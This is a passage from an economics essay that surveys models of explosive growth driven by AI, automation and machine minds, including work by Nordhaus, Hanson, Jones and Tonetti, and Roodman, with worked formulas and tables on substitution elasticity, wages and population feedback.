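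Cheap factories need not earn a high return, as the scenario with idle plants shows. If a household's plant is idle most of the day, a second plant adds almost nothing. Consumers still pay for energy, raw materials, waste disposal, marketing and regulation, and the fixed costs, above all design, usually exceed everything else, as they do for software and music today. The high returns would go to whatever was still scarce. In Bostrom's pairing of superintelligence with nanotechnology, a superintelligence would supply the designs, so the natural inputs would remain scarce.

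To see what those do, let the copying time start at three months, and suppose that land, energy and materials are fixed in supply and always receive the same share of income. As factories multiply, each has less land and energy to work with, and the return falls from its initial 277%:

| Share of income paid for natural inputs | Return after capital grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | A million-fold |
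|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 220% | 175% | 139% | 70% |
| 30% | 139% | 70% | 35% | 4% |
| 50% | 88% | 28% | 9% | 0.3% |

Total growth of 30% requires a return on capital of about 64%. By this rough measure, growth could stay explosive until capital had increased by a factor of about 19 if natural inputs receive half of income, about 130 if they receive 30%, and more than 2 million if they receive 10%. Fixed resources would eventually end explosive growth, but possibly only after an enormous rise in output.

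Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power and the Earth intercepts about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, so energy use growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in about 35 years. The economist William Nordhaus thinks efficiency gains could in principle greatly extend such limits. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he points out that the energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about 10 trillion since the early computer ENIAC. Melting steel and lifting loads have much less room for improvement, because physics sets a minimum energy for each.

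For a factory to copy itself, machines must also do every step, including mining, transport and repairs. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) concludes that automating all production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. One can measure how close an industry is to full automation by tracing each dollar spent on its products through the supply chain and adding up the share that pays for capital rather than labour. At 100%, machines would reproduce themselves without human labour. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) finds that this share is flat or slightly falling for American electronics.

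### Replacing labour with machines

How much machines can add to output while people still do some of the work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about σ% more machines per worker. Let K be capital and L labour, both measured as multiples of today's amounts, and let capital receive a third of income today. Output, also as a multiple of today's, is then

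output = [(2/3) × L^ρ + (1/3) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Keep labour at today's level. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

output = 1 / (2/3 + 1/(3K)).

As K grows, the last term vanishes and output approaches 1.5. With σ = 2, ρ is 1/2 and

output = (2/3 + √K/3)²,

which has no ceiling. With σ = 1, the formula becomes the cube root of K.

| Capital multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
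|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 100 | about 112,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, even unlimited machines make this economy only half as rich again. Growth then falls back to the rate that the growth and improvement of labour allow. If the elasticity is above 1, output per machine eventually stops falling, so people can keep the economy growing by building more machines. The growth rate can then rise at most to the return on capital, which it reaches if people reinvest everything that capital yields.

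That return need not be large. In the earlier economy, 100 units of capital yield 40 units of output and 5 wear out. With σ = 2, the yield falls towards 4.4 units as machines multiply, which is less than the 5 that wear out. If machines could replace workers perfectly, the yield would fall only to 13.3, and growth could reach 8.3% if people consumed nothing. Growth of 30%, with a fifth of output reinvested, requires a yield of 175, as before. Easy substitution removes the ceiling on output, but explosive growth also requires machines at least 13 times as productive as today's. A factory that copied itself in three months would yield 277 units per 100 units of capital.

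In Nordhaus's model, steady improvement in machines leads to explosive growth. He assumes constant labour, σ = 1.25, and capital that becomes 10% more productive every year. As capital's share of income gradually rises, the improvement applies to more of the economy, and after about 70 years growth exceeds the range of his chart. Wages also rise, by 200% a year in year 80, although workers' share of income approaches zero. With σ below 1, the same 10% improvement would eventually stop contributing to growth.

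### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus used seven tests to look for signs in American data that this process had begun. One tests whether consumers are spending a rising share of their budgets on the things that are getting cheaper, since cheap computing speeds up overall growth only if they do. The other six test predictions of his production model.

| Prediction | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
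| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | Across 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, it shifted slightly away from them; in well-measured industries this cut consumption growth by at most 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, and no faster after 1990 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
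| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in 1990–2000 and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital per unit of output rises rapidly | Fell 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year in the same periods | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Software rose from nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012, but computers and similar equipment slipped from 4.5% in 1990 to 3.7% | Positive |
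| Wages grow faster | 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in 1990–2000 and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

Neither positive result implied that a singularity was near. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital receives 80% of income. Extending the trend since 2000 put that date around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would not reach that level within a century. He also considered whether official statistics were missing a boom in free digital services, but estimated that counting people's time online would add only 0.04 percentage points to yearly productivity growth.

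Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* emphasises that the data contradict four of the model's six predictions. However, the tests overlap, and one commenter in the discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* thought they amounted to about two separate pieces of evidence. Linear extrapolation is also a poor way to predict when an accelerating process will take off. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth looks ordinary for decades before it takes off, so his results are good evidence that no take-off had begun by about 2012 but weak evidence about when one might begin.

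In 2021 Nordhaus revised the list, dropping the tests of capital-goods prices and wages and adding a direct test of σ and one of unmeasured productivity. He still concluded that a singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps three of the 2021 tests. It leaves out capital per unit of output because that ratio should eventually fall in an explosion, as each machine produces more. Nordhaus's negative result on that test may therefore be weak evidence against a singularity.

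In July 2026, the laboratory rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, nearly the same two that Nordhaus found positive in 2015. But both continue old trends, and the laboratory counts even the continuation of a trend from before 2019 as evidence. It rated output and productivity growth, where an explosion would have to appear, as neutral. In February, Ma (2026) had reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that productivity growth doubled in 2025, but in July the laboratory found no break from recent levels.

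### Weak links

Most people who expect a break from these trends expect AI to replace nearly all human labour. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that investment could then multiply AI workers as it does machines. Doubling both workers and machines would double output, whereas adding machines alone brings diminishing returns. They considered explosive growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was unwarranted, partly because of physical bottlenecks and regulation. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI does the vast majority of human tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

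In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, Samuel Hammond calls the reports by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu useful thought experiments with a limited method. He cites the historian Ian Morris, who observes that even 3.5% annual growth makes the economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that the world lacks the resources to produce 30 times as much of what it produces now. But this objection concerns the economy's size, so it applies to ordinary growth too. Annual growth of 30% would reach the same size in 13 years. In either case people would have to produce different things, and it is unclear whether they could make that change in 13 years instead of 100.

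A more precise objection comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They model production as a chain of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Every task is then a potential weak link. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a given share of today's output, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

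(1 / (1 − share))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| Share of output that unlimited machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 67% | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the 33% row for a world in which AI does all cognitive work and report a gain of 18%. To match ten years of 30% growth, machines would have to take over 93% of output at σ = 0.5 and 99.8% at σ = 0.3.

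The assumption that nothing else changes leaves out whatever the displaced workers do next. If all the former cognitive workers took up the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, labour in those tasks would double and the gain would be about 48%, which is much better but still far from explosive.

Their evidence for a low elasticity comes partly from studies of capital and labour as a whole, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. They also point to computers' share of income, which has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper.

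All these limits disappear if machines can eventually do every task. Output then grows in proportion to capital, and since capital keeps improving, growth explodes even with σ at 0.3. The elasticity between tasks determines how much the remaining human tasks limit output, but not whether any will remain, so Jones and Tonetti simulate several futures. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075, and for the next 75 years it follows the same path whether or not the last tasks can be automated. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth reaches 6.1% in 2030 and 9.6% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth at either pace eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which the model sets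 at 0.5% a year.

These dates depend on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period. They infer from the answers that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If automation proceeded at half the reported pace, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

They have since raised their fastest case to 13% growth by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come sooner than the model allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also attributes the divide between economists and AI optimists largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth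 will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

### Evidence from software

AI has advanced furthest in software, so bottlenecks should already be visible there. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were also using AI undetected.

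The gains shrink at nearly every step towards a finished product. With all the tools in use, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but made only 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. The number of new apps rose in four large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume. The pattern fits the weak-links formula well. At that elasticity, if writing code were half the cost of producing software, making it free would raise releases by 26%.

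The figure for releases may understate what the newest tools can do. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that it includes no contribution from agents that work on their own, because they cannot release software themselves. The data also omit most software that companies write for internal use. Demirer expects AI to ease the later stages as well, except where they depend on technical or institutional knowledge. With an elasticity of 0.25, releases would still only multiply by 2.2 if machines did the work that makes up 90% of the cost of producing software and people put the same effort as now into the remaining tenth. This limit would disappear only if machines took over that tenth too.

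## Machine minds as a fast-growing population

A machine that can do any job is both capital, because people build it, and labour, because it replaces a worker. If such machines count as people, the population can grow as fast as factories can make computers, and population growth normally exceeds a 3% discount rate. Hanson suggested in 1998 that growth is limited by how fast labour can multiply, and then turned this idea into a formal model.

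### Hanson's production function

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, writes output as

output = T × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where T is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, which he considers conservative. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input multiplies output by only 1.7. The missing 0.23 works like an input that nobody can multiply, such as land.

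At first all labour is human, and cheaper computers make workers more productive. Wages rise in step with output per person. Machine intelligence adds a second kind of worker to labour, L, but nobody builds machine workers while they cost more than their work is worth. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until their pay has fallen to what an ordinary computer of the same cost would earn.

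Hanson assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, technology improves by 1% and computers halve in price every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. With a steady interest rate, other capital grows as fast as output, at a rate y. Spending on computers also keeps pace with output, so the number of computers grows at y + 34.7%. Before machine intelligence,

y = 1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × y + 0.02 × (y + 34.7%)

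y = 2.07% / 0.48 = 4.3%.

Once machines supply nearly all labour, the number of workers also grows at y + 34.7%, and

y = 1% + 0.5 × y + 0.27 × (y + 34.7%)

y = 10.4% / 0.23 = 45%.

Output then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The same formula shows which assumptions matter:

| Change to Hanson's assumptions | Growth before machine minds | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 45% |
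| Computer prices stay constant | 2.9% | 4.3% |
| Humans keep a fifth of labour's exponent (0.05 of the 0.25) | 4.3% | 31% |
| All three exponents a fifth larger, with slower general technology | 4.3% | about 150% |

If computers stopped getting cheaper, the ability to build minds would raise growth only from 2.9% to 4.3% a year. The explosion in this model comes mostly from the falling cost of a mind. This result depends on how much of production relies on inputs that nobody can multiply. The model's share for these inputs, 0.23, may be too high, since Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output below 5%. With a share of 0.05, growth could reach 1% / 0.05, or 20% a year, even if computer prices stayed constant.

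Hanson's simplest version switches abruptly from one regime to the other. In a more gradual version, people's advantage over computers varies by job, and computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Suppose jobs are ranked by the human advantage, and it is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as one quarter of the way up. Hanson calculates that if output per person grew by 22% a year, computers could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years.

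The four years are the time machines need to close a ninefold gap. They have to make up the threefold difference in advantage, and they also have to compete with people who have become cheaper to employ. Wages fall to a third of what they would otherwise be relative to output per person, because people crowd into a quarter of the jobs instead of three quarters. Falling computer prices and rising output close the gap at 34.7% + 22% = 57% a year, which takes 3.9 years. Over that period, output per person more than doubles while the human wage falls by about a fifth.

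Hanson supported such growth rates with a separate extrapolation of economic history. Its median forecast was that around 2025 the world economy would start doubling every one to two years. At its actual 2025 pace, world output would take about 20 years to double. Hanson warned that the forecast was very uncertain, and the growth model itself doesn't predict a date.

### Falling wages and falling consumption per mind

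At 45% growth, the number of machine minds grows at 45% + 34.7%, or about 80% a year. Output per mind therefore falls at 34.7% a year, and so does the wage, for machines and for any human doing the same work. Ten years of this would have the following results:

| | Multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|
| Output | 90 |
| Machine minds | 2,900 |
| Wage, and output per machine mind | 1/32 |
| Human population | 1.16 |
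| Consumption per human, if humans own all the capital | 78 |

Average consumption across all minds collapses, but individual consumption varies widely. Humans who own the machines become very rich, while those who have only their labour to sell are soon destitute. In a conversation recorded in *What the Future Holds*, Hanson agreed that the few remaining humans might keep a high standard of living while most of our descendants, who would be machines, live near subsistence.

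The wage falls exactly as fast as the price of computers, though, so a machine's pay always buys the same amount of computing. Falling wages would therefore make a human who needs food and housing poorer, but not a mind that needs only computing to subsist.

Human wages could also rise again if people insist on being served by humans. If humans keep 0.05 of labour's exponent, output doubles every 27 months, and wages drop at first but then grow by about 30% a year. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and religious services as work that people may want humans to do.

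### Why 0.241 gives a boom and 0.24 gives no steady growth

In the model so far, technology and computer prices improve on a fixed schedule. In a variant, Hanson makes them depend on experience. Technology improves by 0.23% for each 1% rise in everything the economy has ever produced, and computers get 0.89% cheaper for each 1% rise in their cumulative use. He chose these two numbers to reproduce the familiar growth rate of 4.3% a year. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241, with the difference going to machines, then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, compared with 14 years under the fixed schedule. When α is 0.24, the variant has no steady solution.

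The reason is feedback. If output rises by 1%, other capital also rises by 1%, which adds 0.5% to output, and experience improves technology, which adds 0.23%. People also buy more computers, which makes computers cheaper, so people buy still more. The number of computers ends up rising by 1 / (1 − 0.89), or about 9%, which adds 9 × 0.02 = 0.18% to output. Each 1% of extra output leads to another 0.91%, which leads to 0.83%, and so on. The whole chain adds up to about 11.5%.

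Only the human workforce grows for reasons outside this loop. Its growth contributes 0.25 × 1.5% = 0.375% a year, which multiplied by 11.5 gives 4.3%.

Shifting 0.01 of labour's exponent from humans to machines raises the feedback by 0.09. When the human exponent is 0.241, each 1% increase in output leads to a further 0.994%, and the increases add up to 177% instead of 11.5%. At 0.24, each 1% increase leads to slightly more than another 1%, so each round is larger than the one before and growth accelerates without limit.

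| Labour's exponent left to humans (α) | Extra output from each 1% of output | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.913% | 4.3% | 16 years |
| 0.245 | 0.958% | 8.8% | 7.9 years |
| 0.242 | 0.985% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 0.241 | 0.994% | 64% | 13 months |
| 0.24 | 1.003% | no steady rate | – |

These figures use unrounded values. The rounded 0.23 and 0.89 give a doubling time nearer 15 months at 0.241, because so close to the threshold the third decimal place matters. (Hanson's text also has a slip in an intermediate step, where computer prices fall 0.89 times as fast as output grows. The correct figure is about eight times as fast, and his final formula is right.)

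The threshold near 0.24 depends on a very steep learning curve, on which computers become 46% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative use, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much automation the world can absorb. If the learning exponent were 0.5 instead of 0.89, and general technology learned enough faster to keep initial growth at 4.3%, the threshold would be about 0.21. Replacing all human labour would still take the economy far past it. That conclusion is more robust than the threshold, but it holds only if nearly all progress comes from experience and experience keeps producing gains at the same rate. Hanson set this variant aside in favour of the fixed schedule.

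### Whose population growth counts

In either version, machine minds multiply much faster than 3% a year. Whether this puts the economy on the second branch, where savings exceed i/a, depends on whose growth rate n represents.

Take round numbers. Minds multiply at 60% a year while total output and consumption grow at 45%, so consumption per mind falls by 15% a year. With p = 3% and a = 1, the savings rule gives

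r = 3% − 15% = −12%.

But the boom happens because machines earn a high return. If investors keep half of what their projects produce, a market return of −12% means a total return of −24%. The accounting equation then requires a savings fraction of 45% / (−24%), or −188%.

The rule concerns a single saver's own consumption, so it is a mistake to treat the average mind as the saver. Hanson noted in 1998 that his equations allow people to own different amounts of capital, because the rule holds for anyone who plans ahead. It applies to each owner, but does not apply to a machine with no savings and no control over any investment.

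If humans own everything and their population grows by 0.85% a year, their consumption per person grows at 44.15%, and the rule gives a market return of 47.15%. The total return is 94.3%, and the savings fraction is 45 / 94.3, or 47.7%. This is an ordinary first-branch solution, with savings just below the limit of 50%. It also satisfies the finite-value condition, since the market return exceeds total growth of 45%. The machines are capital here, so their growth in number counts toward s × A, not n.

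Philippe Weil's work covers the cases in between. Weil (1989), in *Overlapping Families of Infinitely-Lived Agents*, modelled an economy that new families keep entering without inheriting anything from the families already there. Existing savers then do not plan for the newcomers, so average consumption can grow much more slowly than theirs. In the example, the consumption of existing savers grows at

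45% − 60% × (a newcomer's consumption / average consumption).

| Newcomer's consumption as a share of the average | Growth of existing savers' consumption | Market return they require |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | 48% |
| 10% | 39% | 42% |
| 50% | 15% | 18% |
| 75% | 0% | 3% |
| 100% | −15% | −12% |

The return of −12% is correct only if every new mind immediately consumes as much as the average mind. That would require giving each new machine a full share of the world's wealth.

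Some evidence suggests that interest rates work this way among humans. Gârleanu and Panageas (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Asset Prices*, used household data to separate the consumption growth of people already in the market from the growth of average consumption, which includes each new generation. Over periods of several years, real interest rates moved more closely with the consumption growth of people already in the market. The two growth rates differ only slightly from year to year in a human population, so the evidence comes from small differences that build up over decades, whereas with machines the difference could be 60 percentage points a year.

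At Hanson's growth rates, with the human population growing by 1.5% a year, the savings rule gives a market return of 46.5%. A machine worker must earn that plus the 34.7% it loses in value each year, so its annual wage is about 81% of its price. Everything a human worker without capital will ever earn is then worth only 1.2 years of her present wages, which is also the price of the machine that replaces her. If she followed the savings rule, she would live on less than 4% of her wage in the first year and invest the rest, and after about eight years she would consume as much as she now earns. Few people could do that, so those who start without capital would mostly stay without it. This is another reason to apply the rule to people who already own some.

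### Machines that people own and machines that own capital

Increasing the number of machine minds by 80% a year takes a great deal of investment, and investors must expect to be repaid. Hanson considers two arrangements, one in which investors own the machines and collect their wages, and another in which the machines are legally free but owe their creators the cost of making them. The savings rule is the same under both, because the wages go to the investors either way. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes machines that are free but indebted as "emancipated but broke".

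If the law allowed neither ownership nor debt, copies would keep their wages and the investor would get nothing back. The number of new minds would then grow only as fast as others were willing to pay for them without expecting a return. Population growth therefore depends partly on property law. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) expected runaway growth in numbers if digital minds are allowed to replicate themselves, but they also said that shortages of capital, bans and legal limits on the rate of production could slow it.

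Suppose instead that machines own the capital and leave it to their copies. The copies are now family, and n does enter the rule. What happens depends on how much a machine cares about each additional copy:

| Who saves, with minds multiplying at 60% | Savings rule | Market return |
|---|---|---|
| Machine families that give every copy full weight | p + g | −12% |
| Machine families whose total weight grows half as fast as their numbers | p + n/2 + g | 18% |
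| Machine families that care only about average well-being | p + n + g | 48% |

The families in the top row face the contradiction again. If technology offered them a 48% return, they would plan for consumption per copy to grow by 45% a year. With copies multiplying at 60%, total consumption would have to grow at 105%, but output grows at only 45%, so they could not keep multiplying at that pace on a steady path. With logarithmic utility, their plan also has no finite value, because the number of copies grows much faster than the 3% discount rate. Machines that care only about the average require the same 48% return as a fixed group of owners, and the boom can continue.

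All three rows take the rate of copying as given, but a machine with savings could choose it. *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility* (1988) models this choice for human parents who care about their children. A higher interest rate leads them to have more children, but it does not make consumption grow faster from one generation to the next. That growth depends on changes in the net cost of raising a child. For a machine, the equivalent cost is the price of a copy. If that price halves every two years, consumption per copy could fall with it even while the return on capital is very high, because the family spends its gains on more copies. Machine owners could plausibly reach the falling consumption per mind of Hanson's model in this way, if they value copies roughly as parents value children.

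The two kinds of ownership have very different consequences for humans. Korinek treats people and machines alike, as populations that absorb resources, supply labour and multiply if they get more than they need to survive. In his model, natural resources are fixed and machines keep improving, so human wages and numbers shrink towards zero unless humans keep all the property, machines have no use for the resources that human consumption requires, or machines need some good that only human labour can make. He also rejects the idea that the economy would need human customers, since machines could produce entirely for one another.

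### Whether wages have to fall

Hanson's prediction of falling wages is more disputed than his prediction of fast growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all work with a finite amount of computing power. A worker's labour is then worth as much as the computing power needed to replace her. Output grows as fast as the supply of computing power, and labour's share of income goes to zero, as in Hanson's model. But total wages never fall below their level before the machines arrived.

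Restrepo argues that some workers could always withdraw and produce as they did before. If they would earn more that way, the economy was wasting their labour, which would not happen in competitive markets. He grants that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the people who withdrew would have to compete with the machines for land and energy, but he expects AI to enlarge the supply of both. Hanson's missing 0.23 represents such a resource, and his assumption that it can't grow accounts for much of the disagreement.

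Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion. They compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as natives, whose arrival leaves wages unchanged once people have built enough equipment for everybody. With a fixed input such as land, wages fall if machines replace workers perfectly and all progress goes into improving machines, but not if technology improves human and machine work equally. They also develop a point from Hanson's paper, that machines can become cheaper than workers without improving. As long as someone can build a machine that does every job, at whatever fixed cost, ordinary growth eventually raises wages above the cost of the machine.

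*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers into three groups. In its model, the wages of workers whom AI can replace fall with the price of AI, even as total output rises. The wages of workers whom AI cannot replace rise in line with output, and workers who help produce AI gain even more. Making AI requires human labour in this model, so machines cannot multiply entirely by themselves as they do in Hanson's. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek expects automation to raise wages up to some threshold and then make them collapse, as in the gradual version of Hanson's model.

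### How fast machine labour is growing now

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* restates Hanson's 1998 argument with chips in place of uploads. Companies have been doubling the number of AI chips each year, far faster than the human population can grow. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. Starting from 30 million, continuously compounded growth of 80% a year would produce 3 billion in about six years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labour of AI models is increasing more than twentyfold every year. At twentyfold growth, the same hundredfold increase would take about a year and a half.

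This arithmetic leaves out the time it takes to build capital. Hanson assumes that people can produce any amount of capital and put it to work instantly. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, includes the costs of expanding quickly and lets investment respond to returns, so the stock of AI workers depends on how much computing power the economy can afford to build.

By one measure, computing is also getting cheaper much faster than Hanson assumed when he had its price halving every two years. According to a September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of AI that achieves a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If all computers had become cheaper at that rate, his formula would give growth of nearly 14% a year before machines replaced anyone, and about 305% afterwards. World output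 is growing at about 3% a year. So far, such AI makes up too little of the economy to have the effect that cheaper computers have in Hanson's model.

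## Population and automated research as sources of new ideas

In Hanson's savings model, faster population growth at best leaves growth in output per person unchanged. But in models of research where people produce ideas and ideas make everyone richer, a growing population keeps output per person rising.

### Growth that depends on the number of researchers

The usual equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents it, with the symbols changed to match the ones used here, it is

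yearly increase in T = δ × L^λ × T^φ

where T is the idea stock, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ measures how far past ideas help to find new ones. If φ is positive, they help. If it is negative, the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more effort.

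Dividing both sides by T gives the growth rate of ideas:

g_T = δ × L^λ / T^(1 − φ).

This rate holds steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at the same rate n as the population, the top grows at λ × n and the bottom at (1 − φ) × g_T, so

g_T = λ × n / (1 − φ).

With λ = 1, the long-run growth of the idea stock is as follows:

| φ | n = 1.4% (1998) | n = 0.85% (2026) | n = 0 |
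|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.85% | 0% |
| −2.1 | 0.45% | 0.27% | 0% |

Jones used 0.5 in a simulation of history since 25,000 BCE. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated −2.1 from American data for 1930 to 2015. Output per person grows faster than ideas because people also accumulate capital. If capital receives a third of income, output per person grows 1.5 times as fast as ideas.

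By Bloom's figure, 2% annual growth per person therefore requires research effort to grow by about 4% a year. Rich countries have achieved this by moving a rising share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise forever. Once it stops rising, growth per person depends on population growth, n. If world population peaks in the 2080s, growth per person eventually falls toward zero.

American history fits this theory loosely at best. Population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, but output per person kept growing at about 1.7% a year. Defenders of the theory can reply that Americans use ideas from the whole world, and that the research share rose while population growth fell. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test with data from one country.

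### Kremer's loop and the doomsday of 2026

In 1993 Michael Kremer modelled the historical loop between ideas and population by holding income per person at subsistence.

Suppose that land receives a third of output, so that output is T × L^(2/3) and income per person is T / L^(1/3), where T is the stock of ideas and L is population. If income per person stays constant, L must rise in proportion to T³, so 1% more ideas supports about 3% more people. Suppose also that each person adds the same percentage to the stock of ideas each year, so that doubling the population doubles the growth rate of ideas. The growth rate of population is then proportional to its size.

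Kremer found roughly this relation in population estimates reaching back a million years. For data up to 1960, he estimated the exponent linking population growth to population at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. The loop can continue even if ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and the same land share, growth accelerates as long as φ is above −2, and a smaller land share lowers this threshold.

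Thirty-three years earlier, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They argued that a larger population can grow faster than a small one because people copy each other's innovations, unlike bacteria in a dish, which multiply independently.

That Friday has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. A simple hyperbola with the same end date, drawn through the actual population of 1960, shows when the world left the curve:

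| Year | Hyperbola | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.3 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 7.6 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 31 billion | 7.9 billion |

The curve predicted well for twenty years after its publication and then failed completely, because people began having fewer children as they got richer. Women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in 2015–20. The economist Oded Galor attributes the change mainly to technology, which made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

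Once higher output no longer increases the population, the numerator of the fraction in the equation for g_T no longer responds to the denominator, and growth falls back to the rate determined by n.

### How long until the blow-up

Loops of this kind share a formula for the date at which the model becomes infinite. Suppose that ideas now grow at g0 and that their growth rate rises as the e-th power of the idea stock. If x is the idea stock as a multiple of today's, then

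yearly increase in x = g0 × x^(1 + e).

It follows that x^(−e) falls by e × g0 every year. It starts at 1 and reaches zero, where x is infinite, after

1 / (e × g0) years.

With g0 = 2% and e = 0.5, the time to the singularity is 100 years. Growth reaches 4% in year 50, 8% in year 75 and 30% in year 93, when the idea stock is 225 times today's. On a path like this, each doubling of the growth rate halves the remaining time, so the time left equals the time that doubling took.

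This is the equation that Sandberg discusses, so only a positive e produces a singularity.

### Roodman's fit to world output

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) repeated von Foerster's exercise with better statistics, using output instead of population. His main series starts in 10,000 BCE. He also fitted series that go back a million years, and French output per person as a proxy for productivity in the most advanced economies.

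Roodman's model lets shocks affect later growth, whereas earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth curve through the data and treated every departure from it as noise. In his equation, growth in each short interval depends on the level of output, a constant and a random disturbance. An epidemic that delays an invention leaves the economy smaller, so it also grows more slowly afterwards. The fitted equation gives a range of probable outcomes for every later date.

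His estimate of e is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most historical observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distribution the model predicts from the previous observation. His median estimate for the date of infinite output is 2047, and he estimates the probability that output never explodes at about 10^−69.

Roodman also explains why steady growth is hard to get from theory. He simulates an economy in which technology, capital, population and skills all depend on output. With this feedback, growth almost never settles at a constant rate. In one run, every input except population starts at 0.03117, and the economy stagnates for a long time before growing explosively around 1800. When those inputs start at 0.03107 instead, the economy never escapes poverty.

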